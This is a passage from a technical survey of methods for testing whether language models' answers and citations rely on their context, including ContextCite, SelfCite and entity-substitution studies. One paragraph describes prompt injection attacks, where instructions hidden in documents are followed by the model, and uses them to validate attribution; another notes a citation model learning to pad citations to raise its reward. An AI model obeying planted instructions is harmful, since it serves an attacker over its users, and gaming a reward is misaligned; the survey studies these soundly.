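2. Make 32 or more edited contexts, tossing a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it.
3. For each edited context, measure the probability p of the original statement, with the question and the earlier part of the answer in place.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
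5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

If v₁ is 1 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, and so on for all d sentences, the linear model is:

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

To find the weights, ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty:

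average squared error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The penalty pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of edited contexts needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 edited contexts were enough to show that two of the context's 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The same runs also work for every other statement in the answer.

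The linear formula assumes that the effects of sentences add up, and the museum example shows what happens when they don't. Suppose that the log-odds of "Norway" are 2.2 (a probability of 0.90) if sentences 2 and 3 are both present, and −0.6 (a probability of 0.35) otherwise. Ignoring the penalty, the best linear fit over all combinations is:

predicted log-odds = −1.3 + 1.4v₂ + 1.4v₃

With one of the two sentences missing, this predicts log-odds of 0.1, or a probability of about 0.52 instead of 0.35. Now suppose that the sentences are redundant, so that either one alone gives 2.2. The best fit becomes:

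predicted log-odds = 0.1 + 1.4v₂ + 1.4v₃

ContextCite correctly finds both sentences, which is an advantage over removing them one at a time, but it gives them the same weights whether the model needed both or could have used either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and they suggest holding back a few edited contexts to check its predictions.

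### Two measures of attribution

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated these scores with two measures. The first, the top-k log-probability drop, removes the k highest-scoring sentences and measures the fall in the statement's log-probability:

top-k drop = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the top k sentences)

This measure is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, for a selection of k sentences, where k is fixed. When k = 1, no method can score higher than removing each sentence in turn, because that directly finds the sentence whose removal causes the largest drop.

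The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), covers all the sentences. It takes new random edits, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain in each, and checks whether a higher sum goes with a higher probability of the statement. Suppose that sentences 2 and 3 each score 1.4, sentence 5 scores 0.3 and the others score 0:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability of "Norway" |
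|---|---:|---:|
| 2, 3, 6 | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| 2, 5 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 1, 6 | 0 | 0.20 |

The LDS is the rank correlation between the last two columns. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here the two columns rank the middle two rows in opposite orders, so the LDS is 0.8. Because only the order counts, a method can have a high LDS and still get the size of every effect wrong.

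Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both measures on up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions about Wikipedia articles) and CNN/DailyMail (summaries of news articles). They used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and removed one, three or five sentences for the first measure. With only 32 edited contexts, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives: removing sentences one at a time, attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. The reduction in edited contexts compared with removing sentences one at a time was greatest for TyDi QA, where the average article has 166 sentences and the longest has 872. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi.

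ContextCite had the same kind of advantage that LIME had in ERASER, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted it to random removals and then tested it on removals. Those random removals also delete about half the context, so the scores describe how the model behaves with much less text than it had when it answered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead removed at most three pieces at a time in their own method, to stay close to the original input.

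Prompt injection attacks allow a check that does not depend on such scores, because the cause of the answer is known. Someone hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and it gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of them. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 percent of a small set of handwritten attacks. Planted instructions are easy to find because they have a strong effect and nothing else in the document duplicates them.

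ContextCite appeared to fail in one case. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite picked out a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, instead of the planted text. But the model also refused to discuss that sentence without the planted text, so ContextCite may well have been right.

Pan and colleagues tested ContextCite with a budget of 40 model runs. They compared it with SHAP, which averages a sentence's effect over many combinations of the other sentences, and with their own method, CAMAB, which uses earlier results to choose the next combination to test. The table shows the effect of removing the top-ranked sentence, measured with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA.

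| Method that chose the sentence | Drop in log-probability per token (higher is better) | BERTScore of new answer against old (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| CAMAB | 0.650 | 0.486 |
| SHAP | 0.628 | 0.504 |
| ContextCite | 0.541 | 0.490 |
| Random | 0.041 | 0.782 |

All three methods clearly beat random choice, but the two measures rank SHAP and ContextCite differently. SHAP is ahead when the original answer stays fixed, and ContextCite is slightly ahead when the model writes a new one. The fixed-answer test favours SHAP and CAMAB because Pan and colleagues had both methods use average log-probabilities, which the test also measures, while ContextCite uses log-odds. A difference of this size between two good methods may therefore depend on how the researchers scored the answer.

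Pan and colleagues suspect that ContextCite needs more runs than they allowed. The same concern applies to *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through conversations with AI agents. Its typical conversation had 77 sentences, but its ContextCite runs used only 64 edits, so there were fewer measurements than weights to estimate. LASSO can still produce an answer, but it then relies heavily on the assumption that only a few sentences matter.

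Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation required. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a formula that uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of removals. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed to estimate, with a mathematical guarantee, the effect of removing each sentence. The top-k drop and the LDS remain the usual measures, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes both as existing standards. Such scores are much less informative about whether an answer came from the context or from training. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), ContextCite was no better than chance at telling these apart on one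 model.

### SelfCite

ContextCite searches for evidence after the model has answered. In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues instead used removal tests to improve the citations that a model writes itself. They score the citation of each statement in two parts:

Prob-Drop = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

Prob-Hold = log p(statement | cited sentences alone) − log p(statement | full context)

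Prob-Drop measures comprehensiveness in log-probabilities. Chuang and colleagues call it a necessity score, although they compute it by removing all the cited sentences together. Prob-Hold measures sufficiency with the opposite sign from ERASER's, so a higher score is better.

Suppose that a statement has a probability of 0.40 with the full context, 0.10 without the cited sentences and 0.30 with only those sentences:

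Prob-Drop = log 0.40 − log 0.10 = log 4 ≈ 1.39

Prob-Hold = log 0.30 − log 0.40 = log 0.75 ≈ −0.29

sum = log 0.30 − log 0.10 = log 3 ≈ 1.10

The full-context term cancels in the sum, so the sum compares only the two edited contexts. This does not affect the ranking of citations for the same statement, since they all share that term, but it means a large Prob-Drop can make up for a poor Prob-Hold. If the probabilities were 0.40, 0.02 and 0.06, the sum would again be 1.10, even though the cited sentences alone would preserve only 15 percent of the original probability.

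Chuang and colleagues used the sum in two ways. In reranking, the model writes its answer as usual and then produces ten candidate citations for each statement. Removing duplicates leaves fewer than five on average, and the program keeps the one with the highest sum. For one statement in a summary of a government report, the model originally cited sentences 303, 305 and 306, but the correct citation was 302, 303 and 306. Reranking chose the correct set, though the scores were close (0.578 against 0.547).

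The second use is training. Chuang and colleagues built pairs of answers with the same text, one with the original citations and one with the reranked citations, and trained the model to prefer the reranked version. The training required 2,000 documents with questions, but no human judgments of the citations. Afterward, the model no longer needs to generate and compare candidates, though it still can.

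The researchers started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to cite sentences, and tested it on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark with five datasets of long documents. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged how fully the cited text supported each statement (recall) and how much of the cited text was relevant (precision). The benchmark combines these into an F1 score out of 100. Average F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with reranking, to 77.9 with training alone and to 79.1 with training followed by reranking. Training hardly affected the accuracy of the answers.

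To find out which part of the score was responsible, Chuang and colleagues reranked the same candidates in several ways on HotpotQA:

| Citation chosen | Recall | Precision | F1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Most probable | 62.7 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Longest | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Highest Prob-Drop | 65.6 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
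| Highest Prob-Hold | 66.2 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Highest sum | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |

The lengths are averages over all five datasets. Each score helped on its own, mainly by raising recall, but only their sum clearly improved precision. This fits the toy cases for redundant and joint evidence, in which each test detected omissions that the other missed. Choosing the citation with the highest model probability slightly lowered F1.

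### The length shortcut

The longest citation also beat the original in this comparison, which points to a weakness in the reward. Like ERASER's scores, it tends to be higher for larger selections. In the museum example, "Norway" had a probability of 0.84 with only sentences 2 and 3, and 0.35 without them, so the reward for citing them is log(0.84 / 0.35) ≈ 0.88. A useless citation of all six sentences gets a higher reward, log(0.90 / 0.30) ≈ 1.10, because the probability is 0.90 with the full context and 0.30 without any.

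Chuang and colleagues limited this by rejecting candidates longer than 384 tokens, unless they were a single sentence. But the reranked citations were still slightly longer than the originals, and the model trained on the pairs learned to cite more text instead of better text. On HotpotQA, precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9 after training and F1 from 64.1 to 60.5, while the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens.

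Chuang and colleagues fixed this by making both versions in each pair equally long. If the original citation was shorter than the reranked one, they added random nearby sentences to it, so that length no longer indicated which version was better. With this change, the same training raised precision to 82.3 and F1 to 71.5, with an average length of 105.7 tokens.

Balancing did not fully remove the problem. When Chuang and colleagues increased the training set from 2,000 to 8,000 examples, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4. They attribute this to the training method, which has nothing to stop the model from drifting away from the data and exaggerating its biases. Whatever the cause, a reward that seems sound for choosing among a few existing citations can fail when a model trains on it for longer.

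### Better support or more faithful citations?

The rise in F1 is good evidence that SelfCite improves citations for readers. It doesn't show that the citations are more faithful, because GPT-4o judged only whether the cited text supported the model's statements. For example, a faithful citation of a sentence that the model had misread would get a low score.

The comparison with ContextCite has the same limitation. ContextCite reached an average F1 of 68.9 with 256 runs per answer, compared with 79.1 for SelfCite. Chuang and colleagues attribute the gap to SelfCite choosing among citations the model has already proposed, while ContextCite has to score every sentence. This is plausible, but a method could also lose F1 by correctly identifying influential sentences that don't support the statement. The two results also come from different versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

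There is some indirect evidence of faithfulness. Reranking selects citations with larger effects on the model's own probabilities, so the chosen citations do better on the removal tests by design. This is not guaranteed after training, because the trained model writes its citations without running the tests. A direct check would compare Prob-Drop and Prob-Hold for the trained model's new citations with the same measures for random sentences of the same total length.

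### Information carried by earlier statements

Both ContextCite and SelfCite score one statement at a time and keep the earlier part of the answer, which can hide the effect of the evidence. Suppose the model answers, "Lena Brandt designed the museum. She grew up in Trondheim. So the answer is Norway." Removing sentences 2 and 3 from the context leaves the first two statements of the answer in place, and they contain everything needed for the third. The probability of the third statement might fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, a drop of about 0.01 in log-probability.

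Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. ContextCite may find no source for his age, even though the age follows from a date in the context. In SelfCite, Prob-Drop and Prob-Hold are both close to zero for almost any citation of such a statement, so small fluctuations in the probabilities may decide which citation it selects.

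Scoring the whole answer at once avoids this, because the earlier statements also become less likely when their evidence is missing. But a single score does not show which statement depends on which sentence. Having the model write a new answer without the evidence also works in principle, since it has to produce the earlier statements again. But the researcher must then match statements between two answers that may differ in order, wording and length.

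Another approach traces influence in stages, from the final statement to earlier text and then from that text to the context. This is especially relevant for reasoning models, which write long intermediate "thoughts" before they answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry treated sentences in these thoughts as possible sources, alongside any context, and tested their method on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. *Tokengeist* follows such links back through earlier turns of a conversation. Both ContextCite and an attention-based score could recover how the turns depended on one another, but the attention-based score was better at finding the exact text within a turn and at reaching the original source.

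## Removing, swapping and corrupting evidence

Researchers can test a selection by deleting the evidence and measuring how much the answer's probability falls. They can also swap the evidence, change a fact in it or reword it, and the expected response differs for each edit. The table shows five edits to the museum example, in which the model answers "Norway" and selects sentences 2 and 3. The last column gives the response expected if the model relied instead on the word "Norwegian" in sentence 5.

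| Edit to sentences 2 and 3 | Example | If sentences 2 and 3 produced "Norway" | If "Norwegian" produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | Only sentences 1, 4, 5 and 6 remain | Less confidence, or no answer | "Norway" |
| Keep only them | Sentences 1, 4, 5 and 6 disappear | "Norway" | Less confidence, or no answer |
| Exchange them for evidence from another problem | "Ana Reis founded the Calder Brewery. Reis grew up in Porto." | No answer | "Norway" |
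| Change one fact | "Lyon" replaces "Trondheim" | "France" | "Norway" |
| Rephrase them | "The museum's architect was Lena Brandt. Her childhood home was in Trondheim." | "Norway" | "Norway" |

Deleting evidence can have side effects. Without sentences 2 and 3, the text no longer names the "she" who studied in Edinburgh, and a model might answer "United Kingdom" because Edinburgh is the only city left. Swapping the evidence keeps the context at its normal length and can reveal another kind of error. A model that answers "Portugal" has used the new sentences even though they are about a brewery.

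*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) let models abstain and tested them on four versions of 40 questions about Wikipedia passages. The model should answer when it is given the supporting passage, either alone or with irrelevant passages, abstain when the support is removed, and report a conflict when a contradictory passage appears next to the support. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two much smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, abstained on every question whose support was missing.

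Deswal also counted the questions on which a model responded correctly to all four versions. Gemini did so on 85 percent, Qwen on 50 percent and Llama on 37.5 percent. The two small models, Qwen and Llama, had each answered at least 70 percent of the answerable versions correctly, so accuracy on those versions alone would have hidden much of the difference.

### Random and incomplete contexts

Creswell and Shanahan ran an early version of these tests in 2022, comparing their selection-inference system with two baselines that could see the question when they wrote the answer. Proof + Answer writes a whole chain of reasoning and then the answer. EntailmentWriter + Answer does the same with an existing model that writes its reasoning as a tree of inferences.

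The first test used EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions, each with several answer options and a context of relevant facts. Creswell and Shanahan replaced each context with one from another question. The second test used ProofWriter, whose artificial logic puzzles ask whether a statement is true or false. They kept the rules and withheld the facts. For example, a puzzle might include the rule that wolves are afraid of mice but omit the fact that Emily is a wolf. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

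| System | EntailmentBank, right context | EntailmentBank, random context | ProofWriter, full context | ProofWriter, facts withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selection-inference | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

Selection-inference lost far more accuracy than the baselines in both tests, and Creswell and Shanahan conclude that only their system reliably uses its reasoning to answer. But the baselines always answer, whereas selection-inference returns "Unknown" if it has not found an answer after a set number of steps.

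The paper's example science question has four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The baselines scored close to that, at 30.0 and 23.0 percent, so they may have been guessing rather than recalling facts from training. A system that guessed on 38 percent of the questions and returned "Unknown" on the rest would score about 9.4 percent, the same as selection-inference. "Unknown" is the right response to a random context, so the low score counts in selection-inference's favour, but it is weak evidence that the baselines relied on memory.

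For the logic puzzles, chance is 50 percent because the dataset pairs every statement with its negation. Selection-inference returned "Unknown" in 69.7 percent of cases. If this figure and its accuracy refer to the same questions, it answered about 30 percent of them and got nearly all of those right, while guessing on those would have given correct answers to only about 15 percent of all questions. The remaining rules therefore probably still revealed some answers. Creswell and Shanahan suspect that this happened in the baselines' results, for instance when a rule's conclusion uses the same word as the question.

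EntailmentWriter + Answer scored close to 50 percent with and without the facts. Creswell and Shanahan interpret the 0.1-point difference as a sign that the system took shortcuts. It could equally mean that the system couldn't solve the puzzles, since a model that fails with the right evidence has little accuracy to lose when that evidence is removed.

Both edits also change the whole context, not just the selected sentences. When the selection model is given a random context, it picks new sentences from it, so its original selection isn't tested. The results show that the system depends on its context, but a system that selected the wrong sentences from the right context could show the same fall. To test the selection itself, Creswell and Shanahan would have had to replace only the selected sentences.

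### Why a predicted new answer is stronger evidence

Almost any damage to a text can change a model's answer, so predicting the specific new answer makes for a stronger test than checking for any change. Suppose that replacing "Trondheim" with "Lyon" should change the answer to "France". If the edit only confused the model, and it picked one of 20 countries at random, its answer would change 95 percent of the time but would be "France" only 5 percent of the time. Confusion is therefore a poor explanation if the model answers "France" whenever the replacement is made. The advantage is much smaller for yes/no questions, where random answers would match the prediction half the time.

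A test that counts any change in the response can mislead, as one of Deswal's results shows. A second prompt told the models to classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting before responding. With this prompt, Qwen abstained on only 8 of the 40 questions whose support was missing and reported a conflict on most of the others. For example, it correctly dated an earthquake in Sichuan to 2008, but when the supporting passage was removed, it reported conflicting evidence even though no other date remained. The response changed, but the missing evidence would not explain a report of conflict.

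Even if the model switches to "France", it may be responding to any city in the text without connecting it to the architect's childhood. Replacing "Edinburgh" with "Lyon" in sentence 4 tests this, because the answer should remain "Norway". If the model answers "France" after each of the two edits, it is not using sentence 3 in the way its selection suggests.

Researchers can measure the same shift in probabilities, even when the answer itself stays the same. *Search From the Start* (2026), a study of language models pretrained with search, uses the gap between two log-probabilities:

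preference = log P(original answer) − log P(altered answer)

In one example, the altered evidence gives Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. If the model follows it, the model's preference for 1879 falls and may become negative. Without evidence, the search-trained model did worse than an ordinary one, but it was better at giving the answer the evidence supported, especially when the evidence was altered.

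In the museum example, suppose that "Norway" has a probability of 0.90 and "France" 0.01 with the original text. The preference is log 90 ≈ 4.50. If "Lyon" changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.60, the preference falls to log 0.25 ≈ −1.39. An edit that only disrupted the model might halve both original probabilities, to 0.45 and 0.005. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.45, the drop in the probability of "Norway", while the preference would stay at 4.50.

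Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, found a case where altering facts revealed a large difference that deletion missed. They studied answers based on both a set of passages and the reasoning a model had already written about them. They prepared two versions of the passages, for instance with different birthplaces for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. The model wrote its reasoning from one version, then answered given that reasoning and the other version.

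OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b either continued directly from its earlier reasoning or received a new request containing that reasoning followed by the passages. When the passages and reasoning agreed, deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups. When they disagreed, the model followed the passages in 24 percent of cases in the first set-up and 78 percent in the second. The deletion test therefore measured how much the reasoning helped, but not which source the model would follow in a conflict.

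The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Li and colleagues tested only with new requests, gave a similar result. Removing all the passages changed just 6.9 percent of its answers, even though it followed the passages in 58.4 percent of conflicts. Without the passages, the old reasoning was usually enough to reproduce the answer.

However, a switch in the answer after the edit shows only that the altered text can determine the answer. If the model had already learned the original fact in training, its answer before the edit could have come from either that training or the passage.

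### Entity substitution

Researchers usually alter facts by replacing names, dates or numbers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automated this for questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. The paper's software finds the answer in the passage and replaces every mention of it. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany".

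They chose substitutes in four ways:

- Corpus substitution takes another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as one person for another.
- Popularity substitution takes an entity of the same type from Wikidata, a public database, and controls how well known it is by the number of Wikipedia page views.
- Type-swap substitution takes an answer of a different type and deliberately produces nonsense, such as gates of heaven guarded by the United Nations.
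- Alias substitution takes another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and should change nothing.

Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer, the substitute or something else after the edit. Their summary measure, the memorization ratio, leaves out the third group:

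memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If 20 of 100 answers are the original, 50 are the substitute and 30 are something else, the ratio is 20 / 70 ≈ 0.29. It would also be 0.29 with 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 93 others, although that model mostly fails to give either answer. Papers that report the ratio should therefore also report the share of other answers.

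The main model was T5, a text-generating model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. After corpus substitution, it rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. It returned to the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75 percent. The memorization ratio was 29.5 percent for questions from the training set, but only 1.5 percent for new questions whose answers did not appear in that set. On training questions, the ratio also grew with model size, from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent.

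The model relied on memory partly because Longpre and colleagues had trained it with a single retrieved passage per question, which often lacked the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions for a model trained with several passages at once. Longpre and colleagues reduced their model's ratio from 29.5 to 2.6 percent by adding altered passages to the training data.

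A low ratio may mean that a model has nothing relevant in memory, rather than that it favors the passage over its memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for the questions with the lowest ratios. A correct answer given with the original passage doesn't show that the model already knew it, since the model may have read it there. A no-context baseline, in which the model answers without the passage, can identify the questions where its memory conflicts with the altered passage.

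Entity substitution also has to be adapted to test a selection. Longpre and colleagues edited every mention of the answer in a passage, whether or not the model would have selected that mention. Testing sentences 2 and 3 in the museum example means editing only those sentences. Because "Norway" never occurs in the text, software that searches for the answer would find nothing to replace. The researcher has to change "Trondheim" to a French city and work out that the answer should become "France".

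### Implausible substitutes and leftover clues

A poor substitution can make a model appear to ignore evidence that it actually uses. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name or place, T5 kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions. Keeping it was reasonable here because the altered passages rarely made sense. People judged only 16 percent of these type swaps grammatical, compared with 84 percent of corpus substitutions and 98 percent of the original passages.

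If a test measures only whether the answer follows the text, a model can also succeed by accepting nonsense. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) studied altered medical evidence in which "toaster" replaced the name of a treatment. Inside Qwen-2.5-7B, the representation of "toaster" changed with repetition, and after about six mentions it resembled that of a real medical treatment.

Even grammatical substitutes can clash with the rest of the passage. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 altered questions, mainly to train models to follow their context. Their program draws a replacement for the answer from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers. The replacement must be of the same type as the original, be between 0.3 and 3 times as long, and not already occur in the passage. The program produced an altered question for 56.7 percent of the source questions. Most failures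 occurred because the answer was not a recognisable entity.

In one example, the program replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar", which changed the actor David Soul's birthplace to "Amritsar, Illinois" and produced a mention of the "Amritsar White Sox". A model could use "Illinois" and "White Sox" to infer that the original city was Chicago. The program also leaves pronouns and abbreviations unchanged, so a new name can appear next to a "he" or "she" that no longer fits.

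In another of their examples, the intended answer is wrong. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the expected new answer is "Sri Lanka", but the printed extract still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. A model that reads this sentence and answers "Maldives" would count as having relied on memory. Ju and colleagues found no such leftover text when they checked 200 random examples, but all 200 came from one of their two source datasets, and the rufiyaa question came from the other.

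The museum text has a similar clue. If the researcher changes only "Trondheim" to "Lyon", the museum still owns Norwegian paintings. A model that answers "Norway" may be using sentence 5, recalling the original fact or discounting the altered one. Changing "Norwegian" to "French" as well would remove the clue, but then the researcher couldn't tell which edit produced "France".

Li and colleagues used stricter checks. They started with 2,219 questions whose answers appeared in the supporting passages but not in the irrelevant ones. A language model proposed substitute answers, and the program rejected edits that left behind the original answer, a known alias or, in many cases, a surname. The same model then had to give the original answer from the original passages and the new answer from the edited ones. This left 1,100 pairs of passages, about half the starting number.

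The checks could still miss a translation of the original name or another fact that pointed to it. Li and colleagues therefore reported separate results for cases with the real fact in the passages and the altered one in the reasoning, and for the reverse. Models stuck to their old reasoning more often when it contained the real fact, which either memory or leftover clues could explain. Receiving the passages in a new request helped in both cases, so neither memory nor leftover clues can explain that benefit.

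### Edits that should change nothing

Researchers need both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not, ideally on the same questions. If they used only one kind, a model could pass every test in which the answer should stay the same by always ignoring its context, or many tests in which the answer should change by changing it after every edit.

Alias substitution, which replaces a name with another name for the same entity, is the simplest edit that should have no effect on whether the model answers correctly. Longpre and colleagues accepted either the original name or the alias as correct, yet T5 gave some other answer at least 15 percent of the time. Strict scoring was part of the reason, since of 40 such answers they examined, 40 percent were variants of the original answer that did not match it word for word. The rest included names from elsewhere in the passage and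 invented answers, so the substitution did sometimes make the model fail.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of edits to test agents that search for evidence before answering. All the agents started from Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares agents trained with rewards for their final answers with agents trained by the paper's own method, which replays individual decisions to see whether an alternative would have led to a better result. Each figure is the percentage of correct responses over 300 pairs of original and edited evidence, with eight training runs per method.

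| Edit | Expected response | Ordinary training | Training with replay |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Insert irrelevant text | Same answer | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| Delete evidence | New answer or none | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Change a relation | New answer or none | 58.8 | 69.4 |
| Change the scope | New answer or none | 50.6 | 62.3 |
| Change a value | New answer or none | 61.0 | 71.0 |

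Training with replay improved both kinds of result, so the agent did not simply become more willing to change its answers. But even this agent failed on about 8 percent of the paraphrases. If paraphrasing a selection changes the answer in 8 percent of cases and deleting it does so in 12 percent, general instability could explain most of the changes after deletion.

The scope edits, such as changing "all" to "not all", show a different reason for failure. When told that not all of six sensors had passed a test, the better agent concluded that some had, which doesn't follow because all six could have failed. The agent had read the altered evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion, so a missing or incorrect switch does not prove that a model ignored the text.

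### Altered facts in recent models

Large chat models follow altered text far more readily than T5 did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five of them on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first test, one sentence before each question gave a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film. In the second, the model answered from memory and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. The third used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge instead of the supplied text. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

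| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. The same sentence could therefore determine nearly all of GPT-5.5's answers or very few, depending on the instruction. A substitution test needs to use the same instructions and conversation as the original answer, or it will measure how the model behaves in a different situation.

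The high figures in the first column do not always mean that the text overrode a memory, because the models answered between 40 and 62 percent of the questions correctly without any document. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one on 95.3 percent of questions about obscure subjects and 71.7 percent of those about popular ones.

Some of Llama's resistance was sensible, because some of the random substitutions were implausible. One named John Farrow, a film director who died decades before *Breaking Bad* began in 2008, as the director of the series. Another named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. But most of the answers on which Llama resisted the sentence were ones it could give correctly without a document.

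Jeripity Venkata suggests that Longpre and colleagues found more resistance because their substitutions left clues to the original answer, while fluently rewritten evidence does not. This is plausible, but the new experiment used only short, direct sentences and did not compare the two styles. The models also differ greatly in size and training.

The position of the altered text can matter as much as its wording. Li and colleagues repeated their new-request test with the passages placed before the old reasoning instead of after it. On HotpotQA, the share of conflicts in which the answer followed the passages fell from 74.2 to 37.8 percent for Gemma4-E4B (a small Google model), from 60.1 to 28.8 percent for Qwen3-14B, and only from 78.0 to 70.8 percent for gpt-oss-20b.

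## Testing the evidence that models name themselves

Even when a model returns text without log-probabilities, a researcher can ask it which words or features decided its answer, edit them, and ask the original question again in a new session. In the museum example, the model might name "Trondheim", and the researcher would blank out that word. In the same session, a chat model could read the earlier exchange and may change its answer just to match its explanation.

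### Redaction and the "unknown" option

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy set out an early version of this test in 2024. Other researchers had already tried asking ChatGPT for numerical confidence scores, but the scores were unreliable, and the model resisted choosing between "positive" and "negative" when words were missing. Madsen and colleagues made use of this reluctance by offering "unknown" as an answer. Their test has three steps, each in its own session:

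1. The model classifies a text, for example a film review, as positive, negative, neutral or "unknown". The prompt warns that "[REDACTED]" may replace some words.
2. The model explains the answer in one of three styles. For attribution, it lists the important words and a program redacts them. For redaction, the model blanks out the words itself. For a counterfactual, it rewrites the text so that the opposite answer would be correct.
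3. The model classifies the edited text, with the same prompt as in step 1.

Attribution and redaction explanations pass if the model can no longer classify the text, and a counterfactual passes if the model gives the opposite answer. The model is prompted for words without which the answer "can not be determined", so this is a test of comprehensiveness. Madsen and colleagues replaced words with a visible marker instead of deleting them to keep the sentences grammatical, though the marker may be unfamiliar to a model.

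They tested five open models on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short texts (bAbI and MCTest), and RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. They counted only the texts that a model had classified correctly. No style of explanation worked everywhere:

- Counterfactuals from Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews. Those from Falcon did badly on every task.
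- Attribution worked for the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, only on RTE and bAbI. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral did far better than any other model.
- Redaction gave results similar to attribution, except that the larger Falcon model did unusually well on film reviews and MCTest. On bAbI, it did worse than the smaller Falcon.

Changes to the prompt, such as asking how "a human" would classify the text, made little difference to the largest Llama 2 model's results. But Madsen and colleagues ran each prompt only once, with a low but nonzero level of randomness.

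A model that answers "unknown" whenever several words are missing would pass with almost any list, so the test needs a control that redacts the same number of randomly chosen words. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation.

### Rewriting the text

One of Madsen and colleagues' examples illustrates a further problem with counterfactuals. A reviewer complains that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly seems to take place in America and gives Kelly an Irish accent. The prompt asked for as few edits as possible, but the largest Llama 2 model wrote an almost entirely new review, which called the film thrilling and a must-see. The model then classified this review as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. But because nearly every word changed, the rewrite doesn't show which words had made the original negative.

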